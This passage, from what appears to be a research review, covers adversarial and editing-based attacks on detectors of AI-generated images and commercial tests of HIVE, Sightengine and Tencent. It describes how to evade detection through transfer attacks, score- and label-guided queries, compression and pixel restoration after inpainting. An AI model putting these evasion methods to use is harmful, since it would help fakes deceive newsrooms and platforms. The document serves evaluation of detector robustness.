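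| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independently trained* | | | |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| *One layer on an existing network* | | | |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7% |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2% |
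| DINOv2 with registers | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6% |

Two detectors collapsed, and the other seven lost between an eighth and just over a quarter of their AUROC. The smaller losses might not be due to the attack. As a control, Eddoubi and colleagues added plain random noise with the same caps, and the average AUROC of the seven surrogate detectors fell by 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the cap. Three of the four simple detectors had losses in that range, but the researchers didn't test plain noise on the simple detectors. It is therefore impossible to say whether the attack transferred weakly or any noise of that strength would have had the same effect.

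If attacks transfer poorly to a detector, the detector may be robust, or the surrogates may have been unlike it. For example, attacks prepared on UnivFD reduced Corvi's AUROC by only 4.2%, but a direct attack reduced it to zero. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't attack the nine outside detectors directly, so their figures don't show which of them would withstand a direct attack. For this reason, they describe RAID as a one-way test, in which a detector that fails is not robust but one that passes may still be vulnerable to another attack.

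The Common Weakness Attack, a transfer attack designed for groups of surrogates, is stronger than PGD. It cut the AUROC of held-out surrogate detectors by an average of 85.7% with a cap of 8 steps, while PGD cut it by 81.7% with twice that cap. RAID includes images made with the Common Weakness Attack, but the tests on the nine outside detectors used only the PGD images, so those detectors' losses could be larger under the stronger attack.

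### Detectors built from public parts

Some detectors have few parts that can be kept secret. AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD, have no trained classifier and rely on how well a generator's autoencoder reconstructs an image. If the generator is public, so is its autoencoder, and anyone who made a picture with it already has the detector's main component.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, from August 2026, describes two attacks that use only the autoencoder. With $E$ as the encoder, $D$ as the decoder and $d$ as a measure of visual difference, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that maximises one of these:

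$$\|E(x)-E(x+\delta)\| \qquad\text{or}\qquad d\big(x+\delta,\;D(E(x+\delta))\big)$$

The first formula moves the image's compressed version away from its original value, so that the decoder can no longer reproduce the image well. The second increases the reconstruction error directly. With either formula, the decoder reconstructs the generated image as badly as it does a photograph.

The researchers altered 300 images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and left 100 photographs untouched. All three detectors fell to an AUROC of 0.5 or below once the cap reached 3 or 4 steps. Attacks prepared on one of the autoencoders also worked against the others, so the attacker didn't have to guess which ones the detector used. Midjourney's autoencoder is secret, but the public one from Stable Diffusion 2 was similar enough for both detection and the attack to work.

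At 3 steps, the changes seem faint by SSIM (about 0.96) but more visible by LPIPS (about 0.24 for the first attack and 0.38 for the second). In the main tests, the full version of RDD, which adds a score from the diffusion model, resisted the attacks somewhat better than the simplified version. On 100 Midjourney images, that score became more reliable as the change grew, especially against the first attack.

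Attackers don't always need the autoencoder. Diao and colleagues had already reduced AEROBLADE's average precision from 80.0 to 43.1 with images altered to fool the Wang detector, which works on a different principle.

### What a score adds

SimBA, a simple score-based attack, tries small random changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence. Du and colleagues, who introduced TIGA in July 2026, compared score-based attacks with transfer attacks on the same four detectors. They used only generated faces and had trained every detector on images from the same generator. All the attacks that alter finished images had a cap of 16 steps, and the four of these that use scores could make up to 1,000 queries per image. The success rate counts only faces that the detector had caught before the attack.

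| Attack | What the attacker used | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | One surrogate | 72.7% |
| FGSM (one large gradient step) | One surrogate | 93.5% |
| SimBA | Target's scores | 70.9% |
| BruSLe | Target's scores | 97.1% |
| R²BA | Target's scores | 99.6% |
| Square Attack | Target's scores | Over 99% |
| TIGA | Target's scores and three surrogates | 100% |

Attacks that used scores could succeed almost every time, but not all of them did. SimBA did worse than either transfer attack, although it had access to the target and they didn't. Three of the four attacks that used scores to alter finished images succeeded on 97% or more of the images, so the weak result for the query attack in Mavali and colleagues' study probably reflects its method and its 500 queries more than the value of scores. The comparison also puts the transfer attacks at a disadvantage, since each used one surrogate.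 Du and colleagues had three surrogates available for every target but didn't test an ordinary ensemble attack.

Unlike the others, TIGA changes the image while a diffusion model is still turning noise into a face, rather than after it is finished. At regular intervals, it averages the gradients of the three surrogates to get a promising direction. At every step, it tries ten variations on that direction, querying the target on a small move forwards and a small move backwards along each. The differences between the paired scores show which variations help, and TIGA adjusts the unfinished image accordingly. It makes the largest adjustments in the early, noisy steps so that later steps can smooth over the traces. With 50 steps, this takes about 1,000 queries per image.

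TIGA's faces have fewer visible flaws than those from the other attacks. They averaged 20 on BRISQUE, an automatic quality score on which lower is better, compared with 25 for R²BA, 64 for Square Attack and 102 for FGSM. But like PolyJuice, TIGA has no original picture to stay close to, and it can change features such as hair colour or skin tone.

Du and colleagues also tested five other detectors that had not been used in the attack. Two of them had already missed 78% and 91% of the unaltered faces, so their results are not very informative. The table shows the other three detectors' false negative rates for images that the attacks had tuned to DeiT, a vision transformer. The paper calls UnivFD "Uni".

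| | UnivFD | Effort | PGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.3% | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| Square Attack | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| BruSLe | 33.6% | 56.9% | 0.4% |
| TIGA | 68.4% | 86.3% | 49.1% |

Square Attack fooled its target every time but made the images easier for the three other detectors to catch. An attacker who relied on one service's scores could therefore produce a picture that a different detector flags. TIGA raised the false negative rate on all three, though less when it was tuned to EfficientNet, where the figures were 47%, 67% and 22%. The percentages also suggest a sample of 212 images for TIGA and about 700 for the other attacks. The paper doesn't mention this difference, but the gaps in false negative rate are too large for sample size alone to explain.

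### What hiding the output buys

Hiding the score seems to give little protection when the attacker can accept some visible change. Triangle Attack, which needs only labels, flipped the detector's label on nearly all generated images at an RMSE limit of 13 steps, about as many as the better score-based attacks did in Du and colleagues' tests. Hiding the score may help more at tighter limits, where label-only attacks were much less effective. None of these studies compared score-based and label-only attacks on the same detector with the same images and budgets, so they don't properly measure how much hiding the score helps.

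Hiding the label limits an attacker more than hiding only the score. Without the label, the attacker can't try several versions of an image and keep one that passes, or find out that a surrogate was a poor choice. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. If a transfer attack gets 42% of images through, as one did against Diao and colleagues' vision transformer, someone who needs one particular picture to pass a newsroom's private detector will probably fail. But a spammer doesn't need to know which pictures pass, and posting 1,000 would get about 420 through.

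The label also helps people who don't alter their images. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who wants a fake profile picture can upload one generated face after another until the detector misses one. If it catches 90% of them, this takes ten uploads on average. A silent detector would miss as many faces, but the uploader wouldn't know which ones unless the platform deleted the rest.

Keeping the detector's design secret helps only if the design is unlike anything the attacker can download. The most resistant held-out detector in RAID has such a design, judging an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. With a cap of 16 steps, the six-surrogate attack still reduced its AUROC to 0.36. The detector was also the second weakest of the seven on unaltered images.

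## Do the attacks work on commercial services and on images that have been compressed or edited?

In most of the experiments so far, the detector received the altered image exactly as the attacker had made it. Pictures on the internet rarely reach a detector unchanged, because platforms usually shrink uploads and save them as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, and people crop or retouch pictures before posting them. This processing can destroy the attacker's changes, but it can also help the attacker by destroying the traces that a detector relies on.

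### Compression without an attack

Mavali and colleagues measured the damage that processing alone does. Their medium setting imitates an ordinary upload to social media by shrinking each image to 75% of its size and applying JPEG compression at quality 50 out of 100. Their heavy setting imitates several reposts by blurring the image, halving its size, compressing it much harder and adding random noise.

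At a 5% false positive rate, the four detectors missed an average of 40.3% of unprocessed generated images, 51.5% after medium processing and 65.2% after heavy processing, all without any attack. The query attack in the same study, which used up to 500 queries per image, raised the false negative rate on unprocessed images to 68.1%, so heavy processing alone raised it almost as much.

Mavali and colleagues ran these tests as simulations instead of uploading images to live platforms, because terms of service restrict such tests and a platform can change its compression at any time, which would make the results hard to repeat.

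Other work links compression to errors on images that nobody deliberately processed. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors got 106 of 2,000 images wrong. The misclassified images were more heavily compressed, with a median size of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the rest. Three of the five detectors depend on fine traces that compression removes. But the comparison pools 66 false positives with 40 false negatives, so it doesn't show how much compression adds to the false negative rate.

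Some newer detectors are much less affected by compression and resizing, at least on standard test images without an attacker. *HEDGE* (2026), which combines several detectors, had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on real and on generated images) of 98.3% on five standard test collections. Its average was 97.8% after JPEG compression and 98.4% after resizing. NPR, an older detector in the same comparison, fell from 65.6% to 46.2% after resizing.

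### How much of an attack is left

Compressing or editing an image affects an attack only if it happens before detection. If a platform checks the original upload and compresses it afterwards, the detector receives the attacker's changes intact. If the platform compresses the image first, the outcome depends heavily on how the attacker made the changes.

UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector, is the clearest case in Mavali and colleagues' study. The table gives its false negative rate at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the three datasets. Random guessing at that false positive rate would miss 95% of AI-generated images. Every attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps.

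| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 39.1% | 33.6% |
| Three surrogates | 100% | 91.9% | 85.7% |
| Three surrogates, varied input | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| One pattern for all images | 99.2% | 65.2% | 83.7% |
| Up to 500 queries to the target | 78.7% | 63.2% | 81.9% |

Medium processing greatly weakened the single pattern and somewhat weakened the query attack. It had no effect on the varied-input attack, which randomly resizes or otherwise transforms the image while computing the changes. Changes that work at many sizes are likely to still work after a platform resizes the image.

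The last column is harder to interpret. Without an attack, heavy processing did not seem to harm UnivFD, whose accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 80.9% to 82.7%. The query attack typically changes colour values by less than one step, and heavy processing adds noise of about 25 steps, which should mostly hide those changes. Yet the false negative rate was 81.9% with the attack and 33.6% without it, so the figure for unattacked images may be too low.

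In the dataset-by-dataset results, the four detectors' average AUROC under the varied-input attack was 2 without processing, 9 after medium processing and 44 after heavy processing. The paper's summary gives 28 for heavy processing. Both figures are below 50, so the detectors still ranked images worse than chance. The ordinary three-surrogate attack lost more of its strength, with averages of 14, 43 and 54.

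Processing can also defeat a detector that withstood the attack alone. The query attack barely affected Corvi on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, leaving its AUROC at 98.5. Medium processing of the same attacked images lowered it to 86.0, and heavy processing lowered it to 51.9. Corvi depends on fine detail, which compression removes.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested milder compression, at JPEG quality 75, on attacks that they had prepared on six surrogates. The table shows the relative fall in AUROC, in per cent, before and after compression at their three caps:

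| Detector | 8 steps | 8, JPEG | 16 steps | 16, JPEG | 32 steps | 32, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 75.3 | 21.4 | 86.5 | 45.2 | 88.9 | 65.2 |
| DRCT, CLIP | 93.6 | 29.1 | 97.6 | 55.3 | 98.6 | 69.1 |
| Wang | 53.8 | 47.5 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Corvi | 73.4 | 55.2 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 94.8 | 93.1 |

Compression weakened the attack far more on the two CLIP-based detectors than on the two convolutional ones. An attacker can recover part of the lost effect by making larger changes to the image, but these are easier to see. Eddoubi and colleagues compare every result with the AUROC on clean, uncompressed images, so the figures after compression include any harm that compression does by itself. The attack's own contribution may therefore be smaller than the figures in the table.

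At 16 steps, mirroring the image changed the relative fall by at most 7.9 percentage points. Shrinking the image from 256 to 64 pixels a side and enlarging it again reduced the fall to between 3% and 61%, depending on the detector, but also removed most of the image's content.

Eddoubi and colleagues didn't design their attack to withstand processing. They expect that doing so would make it transfer less well to unfamiliar detectors. Mavali and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for random resizing. The varied-input attack both transferred better and withstood processing better than the ordinary three-surrogate attack.

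Querying the target also helps an attacker when the service compresses every image before checking it. The labels then reflect the compression, so the search finds changes that work despite it. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with their label-only attack on face forgery detectors. Compression made the attack slightly less efficient, but it still succeeded on every face.

### Ordinary edits as an attack

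*WildFakeToolBench*, published in October 2026, tests a much wider range of edits than compression and resizing. It uses 156 small programs that GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote from descriptions of editing operations on public web pages, including forums, photography blogs and the sites of AI image tools. The programs run on an ordinary computer, and the model had no access to any detector's output when it wrote them or chose their settings.

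The researchers gave the same 21 prompts to five generators (Midjourney, Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 2, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Qwen-Image-2.0), producing 105 test images. Four of the six detectors are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and the other two are ordinary image classifiers. One of the vision-language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked whether the images were AI-generated.

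For each image, GPT-4o-mini proposed five settings per program. The researchers discarded any edited version whose structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was below 0.75, and counted a success if the detector labelled any of the remaining versions "real". The paper's success rates cover only images that the detector had caught before editing, so the false negative rates below also count the images it had already missed.

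| Detector | No editing | Average program | Best program | Best set of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 4% | 7% | 48% | 92% |
| SIDA-13B | 6% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| FakeShield | 39% | 46% | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31% | 46% | 77% | 91% |
| CommForensics | 54% | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| AIDE | 19% | 38% | 100% | 100% |

FakeVLM's miss rate is 7% or 92%, depending on how many edits the attacker can choose from. The average program hardly affects this detector. In the last column, an image counts as missed if any of up to 75 edited versions passes. The attacker can run the four programs alone or together, with five settings for each combination. With eight programs, there are up to 1,275 versions per image, and each detector misses at least 80% of the images it previously caught.

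Such figures rise quickly by chance alone as more versions are tried. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 23% of the time with five versions and 98% of the time with 75. The actual rise is slower because real edits aren't independent, and an image that is still detected after one blur will probably be detected after another. An attacker who sees the label can find the version that passes with up to 75 queries. Someone who has to post a picture without checking gets a success rate much closer to the average program's, and probably below it, because even that average counts the best of five settings.

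Choosing the best program after seeing the results also exaggerates how good it is. The average program flipped about 5% of the 99 images that SIDA-13B had caught. If all 156 programs were equally good, the best would still flip about 11% by chance. The best one actually flipped 25%, so some programs are better than others, but the winner would probably do a little worse on new images. The researchers also chose the pool of eight for its results on these same 105 images.

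Six standard operations from the research literature, such as adding noise or blur, served as a comparison. The best of the six flipped between 7% and 55% of the caught images, depending on the detector, while the best web-derived program flipped between 25% and 100%. The comparison favours the web-derived programs because there were 156 of them and only six standard operations. Only 3 to 25 of the 156, depending on the detector, beat the best standard operation. Applying more edits in sequence didn't reliably flip more images. The best sequence had four steps against FakeVLM and three against SIDA-13B, partly because longer sequences distorted more images beyond the similarity limit.

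That SSIM limit of 0.75 is fairly loose. It falls between the averages for RAID's attacked images, which are 0.85 at a cap of 8 steps and 0.63 at 16 steps. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee a natural-looking result, according to the paper that uses it. The test included no photographs, so it didn't measure false positive rates.

AIDE's results depend heavily on the type of test. In RAID, attacks with a cap of 16 steps lowered its AUROC by only 22%. Here, a single editing program made AIDE miss every image. However, the tests used different images, and RAID's figure measures how well AIDE's scores rank the images, not whether it labels them correctly.

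### HIVE

Commercial services are harder to study because outsiders don't know their design or training data and can usually test only a few images. Mavali and colleagues submitted 200 images to HIVE through its public website. They had prepared the attack on research detectors, so it needed no information from HIVE.

HIVE was almost perfect on the unaltered images, with an average AUROC of 98.9, but the attack lowered this to 76.6. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of generated images that HIVE caught fell from 99% to 30%. Mavali and colleagues informed the company before publishing, and its team confirmed that the results were valid.

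The results for Chameleon show how much depends on the threshold. With a cap of 8 steps, the rates work out as follows for 100 altered images of each kind:

| | HIVE's suggested threshold (0.9) | Threshold for a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images caught | 82 | 30 |
| Generated images missed | 18 | 70 |
| Photographs wrongly flagged | 31 | 5 |
| Precision | 73% | 86% |

The attack also raised the photographs' scores. To reduce the false alarms from 31 to 5, an operator would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss 52 more generated images.

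If few people tamper with photographs, the operator would have no reason to move the threshold, and 18% is the better estimate of how many attacked images would pass. The 70% figure applies when people tamper with both photographs and generated images and the operator still insists on few false alarms. Even at 18%, an attacker who can use any of several pictures would need only five or six attempts on average.

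The sample is small. Even if all 200 images had come from Chameleon and half of them were generated, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure would be about 60% to 78%.

### Sightengine and a second test of HIVE

Eddoubi and colleagues tested another service, Sightengine, with a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. The picture had spread on social media in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine labelled the original "fake" with 70% confidence. After the researchers added changes computed on a single surrogate, Corvi, the service labelled the picture "real" with 91% confidence.

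They also ran a small test of Sightengine and HIVE with 50 photographs, 50 generated images and attacked versions of those generated images. The attacked versions came from RAID, so the attacker had seven surrogates and no contact with either service. Both services labelled all 50 photographs correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

| Service | Missed before the attack | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|
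| Sightengine | 17 of 50 (34%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| HIVE | 20 of 50 (40%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

Sightengine missed all 50 images after the attack, so its true false negative rate is probably at least 93%. HIVE missed only eight more images than before, and the confidence interval for its false negative rate after the attack runs from about 42% to 69%. Eddoubi and colleagues call the results preliminary.

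HIVE's 40% before the attack is surprising, because it caught 99% of unaltered images in Mavali and colleagues' test. The 0.5 threshold doesn't explain the gap, since the suggested threshold of 0.9 could only have added misses. The images are a likelier reason. RAID's generated images have the same file format and compression strength as the photographs they are paired with, and the researchers cropped them to 256 by 256 pixels, so HIVE had fewer and more damaged traces to detect. On such images, HIVE's errors without an attack account for most of its misses under attack.

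### Tencent

Chen and colleagues (2023) used a service's answers to guide their attack, which neither of these tests did. The service detects face forgeries and is run by the Chinese company Tencent. They took 100 random frames of manipulated faces from FaceForensics++ and allowed up to 1,000 queries for each. The service returns a score, but they reduced it to a label with a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | Success, cap of 16 steps | Success, cap of 32 steps |
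|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' attack | 66% | 75% |
| SignFlip | 40% | 74% |
| RayS | 0% | 0% |

Their own attack needed a mean of 80 queries per success at the smaller cap and 38 at the larger, with a median of 12 at both. The 66% figure is based on 100 faces, so its confidence interval runs from about 56% to 75%. The paper doesn't give the service's error rate before the attack, so these figures can't be converted exactly into false negative rates.

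RayS failed against Tencent's service because its starting image is so dark that the service could not find a face in it and refused to process it. This had little to do with the detector's robustness. RayS often had a 100% success rate against research detectors, which accept any image. A preliminary check such as face detection can block one attack completely without affecting another.

Chen and colleagues also sent the faces that got past the forgery detector to Tencent's face recognition service, since an impostor might have to pass both checks. The reported pass rates are 38% at the smaller cap and 27% at the larger. Both rates, like SignFlip's, are whole numbers, which suggests they are shares of all 100 frames. At the larger cap, more faces got past the detector, but they were more distorted, so fewer matched the right person.

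### Photographs with a small generated part

The largest of these commercial tests used inpainting instead of adversarial perturbation. In inpainting, a generative model fills in a selected region of a photograph. The model usually re-creates the whole picture, so pixels outside the region also change slightly. For *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) restored the original pixels outside the edited region. Some popular editing tools already save pictures this way.

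HIVE and Sightengine, two commercial services, were each tested on 1,000 images. HIVE's false negative rate was 17% on ordinary inpainted images and 90% after the original pixels outside the inpainted area were restored. Sightengine's rose from 14% to 88%. The generated content was identical in both versions. Both services wrongly flagged about 1% or fewer of untouched photographs, so their false positive rates alone would not have revealed the failure.

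Whether these misses are errors depends on what the service claims to detect. In the full benchmark, the median edit covers about 4% of the picture, and the rest is a genuine photograph. HIVE's documentation, *Image and Video Detection*, says the model determines whether an image is "entirely AI-generated", but it also lists two inpainting tools among the sources the model can recognise. The result doesn't show how HIVE would classify a fully generated picture. It still matters to newsrooms, because a small edit to a real photograph can change what the photograph seems to prove.

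### Which version did the researchers test?

Each of these results applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test. Sightengine's *API Changelog* records a major upgrade in May 2026 that added support for detecting AI edits, which may have changed its response to inpainted pictures. The changelog lists only changes that users would notice. Sightengine says there that it often improves accuracy without listing the change, so a customer can't tell from the changelog whether the model that missed all 50 of RAID's attacked images is still in use.

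HIVE has evidently extended its detector, since its documentation now lists generators newer than the first version of RAID, such as GPT Image 1.5 and Seedance 2. The page advises customers to adjust the suggested threshold to their own use, but it gives no error rates, with or without an attack. HIVE confirmed Mavali and colleagues' results, which established that the weakness was real but not that the company later fixed it. Tencent's service was tested even earlier, in 2023, so the result provides little evidence about what the company runs today.

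The published tests also don't measure how often an attacked image gets past a commercial detector after a real platform has compressed it. Researchers sent attacked images directly to HIVE and Sightengine, while the compression experiments used research detectors.

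## Why are detectors so easily moved, and what do their errors reveal?

An attacker with full access to a detector can find nearly the smallest change that flips its label. White-box experiments therefore measure how close an image is to the decision boundary, without the query limits and mismatched surrogates that complicate black-box results.

Carlini and Farid attacked the Wang detector with 10,000 generated images, using a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. They measured each change as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.02 cut the share of generated images caught to 50%, and a distance of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Changing a single colour value by five steps out of 255 gives a distance of 0.02. Spread over all 150,528 values in the picture, that distance is an RMSE of about a hundredth of a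 step. Saving the picture as a PNG, which rounds every value to a whole step, erases the attack.

Carlini and Farid report that an object classifier with the same architecture as the detector needs a distortion over 16 times larger to fall to chance, although their discussion puts the ratio at roughly 10. Either figure may overstate the gap, because chance is 50% for a detector but 0.1% for a classifier with 1,000 categories, which is much harder for an attacker to reach. If the classifier's figure is based on 0.1%, the comparable distortion for the detector is 0.1, and the ratio falls to a little over three.

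### Small changes and faint traces

Carlini and Farid let each colour value move by only one step, which flips its lowest bit, so that the changes would survive saving. They also altered as few pixels as possible. Changing 1% of the pixels got half the generated images past the detector, changing 4% got 90% past, and changing less than 11% got nearly all past.

Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose that changing any one of an image's $n$ colour values by one step shifts the detector's score by the same tiny amount $w$. An attacker who moves every value one step in the right direction shifts the score by $nw$. Random one-step changes mostly cancel and typically shift it by only $\sqrt{n}\,w$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the attack is therefore about 388 times as strong as noise of the same size. This arithmetic applies to any image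 classifier, so it doesn't explain why it takes smaller changes to fool detectors than object classifiers.

The usual explanation is that detectors rely on faint traces left by the generator. A network can recognise a bus by its large shapes and strong contrasts, which a one-step change barely affects. But a generator's traces can be so weak that Corvi and colleagues had to average 1,000 noise residues to make them visible. A change of similar strength can therefore mask or imitate them.

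Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the Wang detector on 2,000 images and got a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that compression left an artefact in the training data. If so, the detector had partly learned to recognise how a file was compressed.

RAID offers a partial test because its generated images have the same format and compression strength as its photographs. On these images, the published Wang detector had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, though the unfamiliar generators could also explain this score. After Eddoubi and colleagues retrained the detector on images matched in the same way, its AUROC rose to 0.99, so compression can't be the only usable trace. A white-box attack with a cap of 16 steps still reduced the AUROC to zero, but an attack that large doesn't show whether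 the retrained detector is still sensitive to single-step changes.

An attack can fool a detector without erasing the generator's traces. If it changes only 1% of the pixels, the traces in the other 99% remain. Diao and colleagues also tested two tools designed to remove traces from generated faces. TraceEvader got at most 11% of ProGAN images past any of six detectors. FakePolisher got 95% past the Wang detector but only 15% past a vision transformer. The attack by Diao and colleagues, which doesn't try to remove traces, got 39% past the vision transformer and at least 98% past every other detector. The two tools may have done worse partly because the images weren't faces.

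### Generated images are often easier to disguise

Carlini and Farid also altered photographs to make the detector classify them as generated. To succeed with half the photographs, they had to change just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% for generated images.

Ojha and colleagues' account of the Wang detector fits this result. If the detector recognises ProGAN's traces and labels everything else "real", an attacker can disguise a generated image by disrupting one pattern, but must add that pattern to a photograph to have it labelled fake. Diao and colleagues suggest that detectors using texture or frequency similarly overfit to a few monotonous patterns, which a slight disturbance can break. On LGrad, their transfer attack flipped 86% of generated images but only 15% of photographs. On GramNet, it flipped 99% of generated images and 76% of photographs.

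Using labels alone, FBA2D found a difference in the same direction on the Wang detector, but other detectors behave differently. UnivFD resisted Diao and colleagues' attack better on generated images than on photographs, and they do not explain why. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, compared four convolutional detectors with four CLIP-based ones, all trained on the same images. When they transferred attacks between the two families, the convolutional detectors were more vulnerable on generated images. The CLIP-based detectors were more vulnerable on photographs, but only when the changes were large enough to degrade the picture noticeably.

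The asymmetry therefore depends on the detector and can also depend on the attack. In FBA2D's tests of a vision transformer at the strictest distortion limit, searching the lowest 10% of frequencies flipped more photographs than generated images. Searching the lowest 20% did the opposite, flipping 51% of photographs and 84% of generated images.

### Does noise make an image look generated?

Two papers seem to contradict each other on why noisy starts fail. Chen and colleagues (2023) report that noise makes a face look fake, while FBA2D places generated content in a small region, and enough noise should push an image out of that region.

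A small region would explain FBA2D's near-zero success rate only if that test used photographs alone, which the paper doesn't specify. With equal numbers of photographs and generated images, the rate should have been about 50%.

Both papers may be right about their own detectors. A face forgery detector learns to separate real video frames from manipulated ones, so it may respond to signs of tampering in general. A detector trained on ProGAN images may respond to something much narrower. An image that is mostly noise resembles nothing in either training set, so its label could be an accident of training.

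Random noise also doesn't necessarily push an image out of a small region. Random changes mostly cancel, so an image can stay inside the region under moderate noise even if the edge is very close in one particular direction. To help settle the question, researchers could add increasing amounts of noise to photographs and generated images separately and count the labels for each. Neither paper reports such a test.

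### Which frequencies matter

FBA2D's comparison of frequency bands also gives some evidence of which frequencies detectors rely on. At the middle distortion limit, searching the highest 10% of frequencies flipped the verdict on only 14% to 17% of generated images on three detectors, compared with at least 97% for the lowest 10%. For photographs, a mixture of the lowest and highest frequencies worked best. On the Wang detector, it flipped the verdict on 54% of photographs, compared with 36% for the lowest 10% alone. FBA2D concludes that detectors judge generated images mainly by low frequencies and photographs by both low and high frequencies.

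These results depend partly on how hard each band is to search. On MobileNet, widening the band from the lowest 10% to the lowest 30% cut the share of photographs flipped from 81% to 9%, even though the wider band contains the narrower one. The detector was just as sensitive, but the attack had to search many more directions with the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the bands by experiment, and they acknowledge that they studied frequencies on the Wang detector and that other detectors differ.

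De Rosa and colleagues avoided the search problem by using gradients. For each detector, they computed perturbations for 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images, then averaged the perturbations' frequency spectra. The perturbations were strongest at medium and high frequencies for convolutional detectors, and at medium and low frequencies for CLIP-based ones. The CLIP spectra also had a cross shape because these networks cut an image into blocks of 14 or 16 pixels a side.

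They then checked the difference without an attack, by filtering fine detail out of the images. The CLIP-based detector did best with a filter bandwidth of 0.2, while a comparable convolutional detector needed 0.3 to reach a similar level. The evidence for a frequency difference between these families is fairly convincing because two quite different tests support it.

De Rosa and colleagues' experiments may explain why low frequencies worked so well in FBA2D's tests on the Wang detector. That detector shrinks the image in its first layer, and in the experiments, perturbations against the detector with this design were at lower frequencies than those against the other convolutional detectors.

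But relying on lower frequencies doesn't make a detector safe. Three of the four white-box attacks succeeded every time on all eight detectors. Frequency content helps predict which attacks will transfer to a detector, but all eight had weaknesses in the frequencies they used.

### What shared failures reveal

If a change computed on one detector also fools another, both must be sensitive to that change. Transfer can therefore serve as a rough test of whether two detectors use the same evidence. In RAID, attacks transferred well among CLIP-based detectors and between the Wang and Corvi detectors, but poorly between these two groups. De Rosa and colleagues found the same divide, with success rates between groups below 46% at the weaker of their two main attack strengths.

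"Convolutional" and "transformer" are too crude as categories, though. Three of De Rosa and colleagues' convolutional detectors don't shrink the image in the first layer. Attacks transferred well among these three but not to the fourth, which does shrink it there. One of the three uses ConvNeXt and the other two use ResNet-50, so the first layer seems to have mattered more than the rest of the network. RAID's strong transfer between the Wang and Corvi detectors, which also differ in this layer, doesn't fit this pattern well. This may be because RAID's cap of 16 steps probably allowed larger changes.

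Diao and colleagues mapped which frequencies most affected each detector. The maps for the Wang detector, DenseNet and Swin were very similar. The vision transformer's map had less in common with them, even though Swin is also a transformer. Attacks prepared on the Wang detector transferred better to the detectors with similar maps. They flipped the classification of 98% of ProGAN-dataset images on DenseNet and 95% on Swin, but 52% on the vision transformer, counting both real and generated images.

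Shared errors on unaltered images are weaker evidence that detectors rely on the same features. Diao and colleagues trained the Wang design, Swin and the vision transformer on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each caught less than 2% of the images from ADM, a different diffusion model. None of the three had trained on ADM images, which could produce the same errors even if they relied on different features.

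### Are accurate detectors easier to fool?

Diao and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often where a detector is more accurate. The table shows their results for the Wang design trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, with Swin as the attacker's surrogate:

| Generator | Generated images caught before attack | Both classes flipped | Photographs flipped | Generated images flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
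| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.6% | 44.2% | 3.4% | 85.1% |
| Wukong | 96.1% | 44.9% | 3.6% | 86.3% |
| Midjourney | 24.7% | 22.9% | 3.0% | 100% |
| ADM | 1.2% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| BigGAN | 0.2% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 100% |

The combined flip rate for photographs and generated images is higher where accuracy is higher, but the rate for generated images alone is lower. When the detector catches few generated images, most of the images it labels correctly are photographs, which the attack rarely flips, so the combined rate is low. With 1,000 Midjourney images and 1,000 photographs, the detector would label 247 and 994 correctly. The attack would flip all 247 generated images and about 30 photographs, or 22% of the 1,241 correctly labelled images, close to the reported 22.9%.

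The correlation therefore comes mainly from how the rate combines the two classes. The opposite trend among generated images probably does reflect the detector's behavior, since images it barely catches should be easy to flip. But the 100% rates for ADM and BigGAN are based on the very few images the detector caught.

Comparing detectors doesn't support the rule either. The CLIP version of DRCT had the lowest AUROC of RAID's seven detectors on unaltered images, yet it lost the largest share of that score under the six-surrogate attack. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that good performance on unaltered images doesn't imply robustness.

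### A limit that applies without an attack

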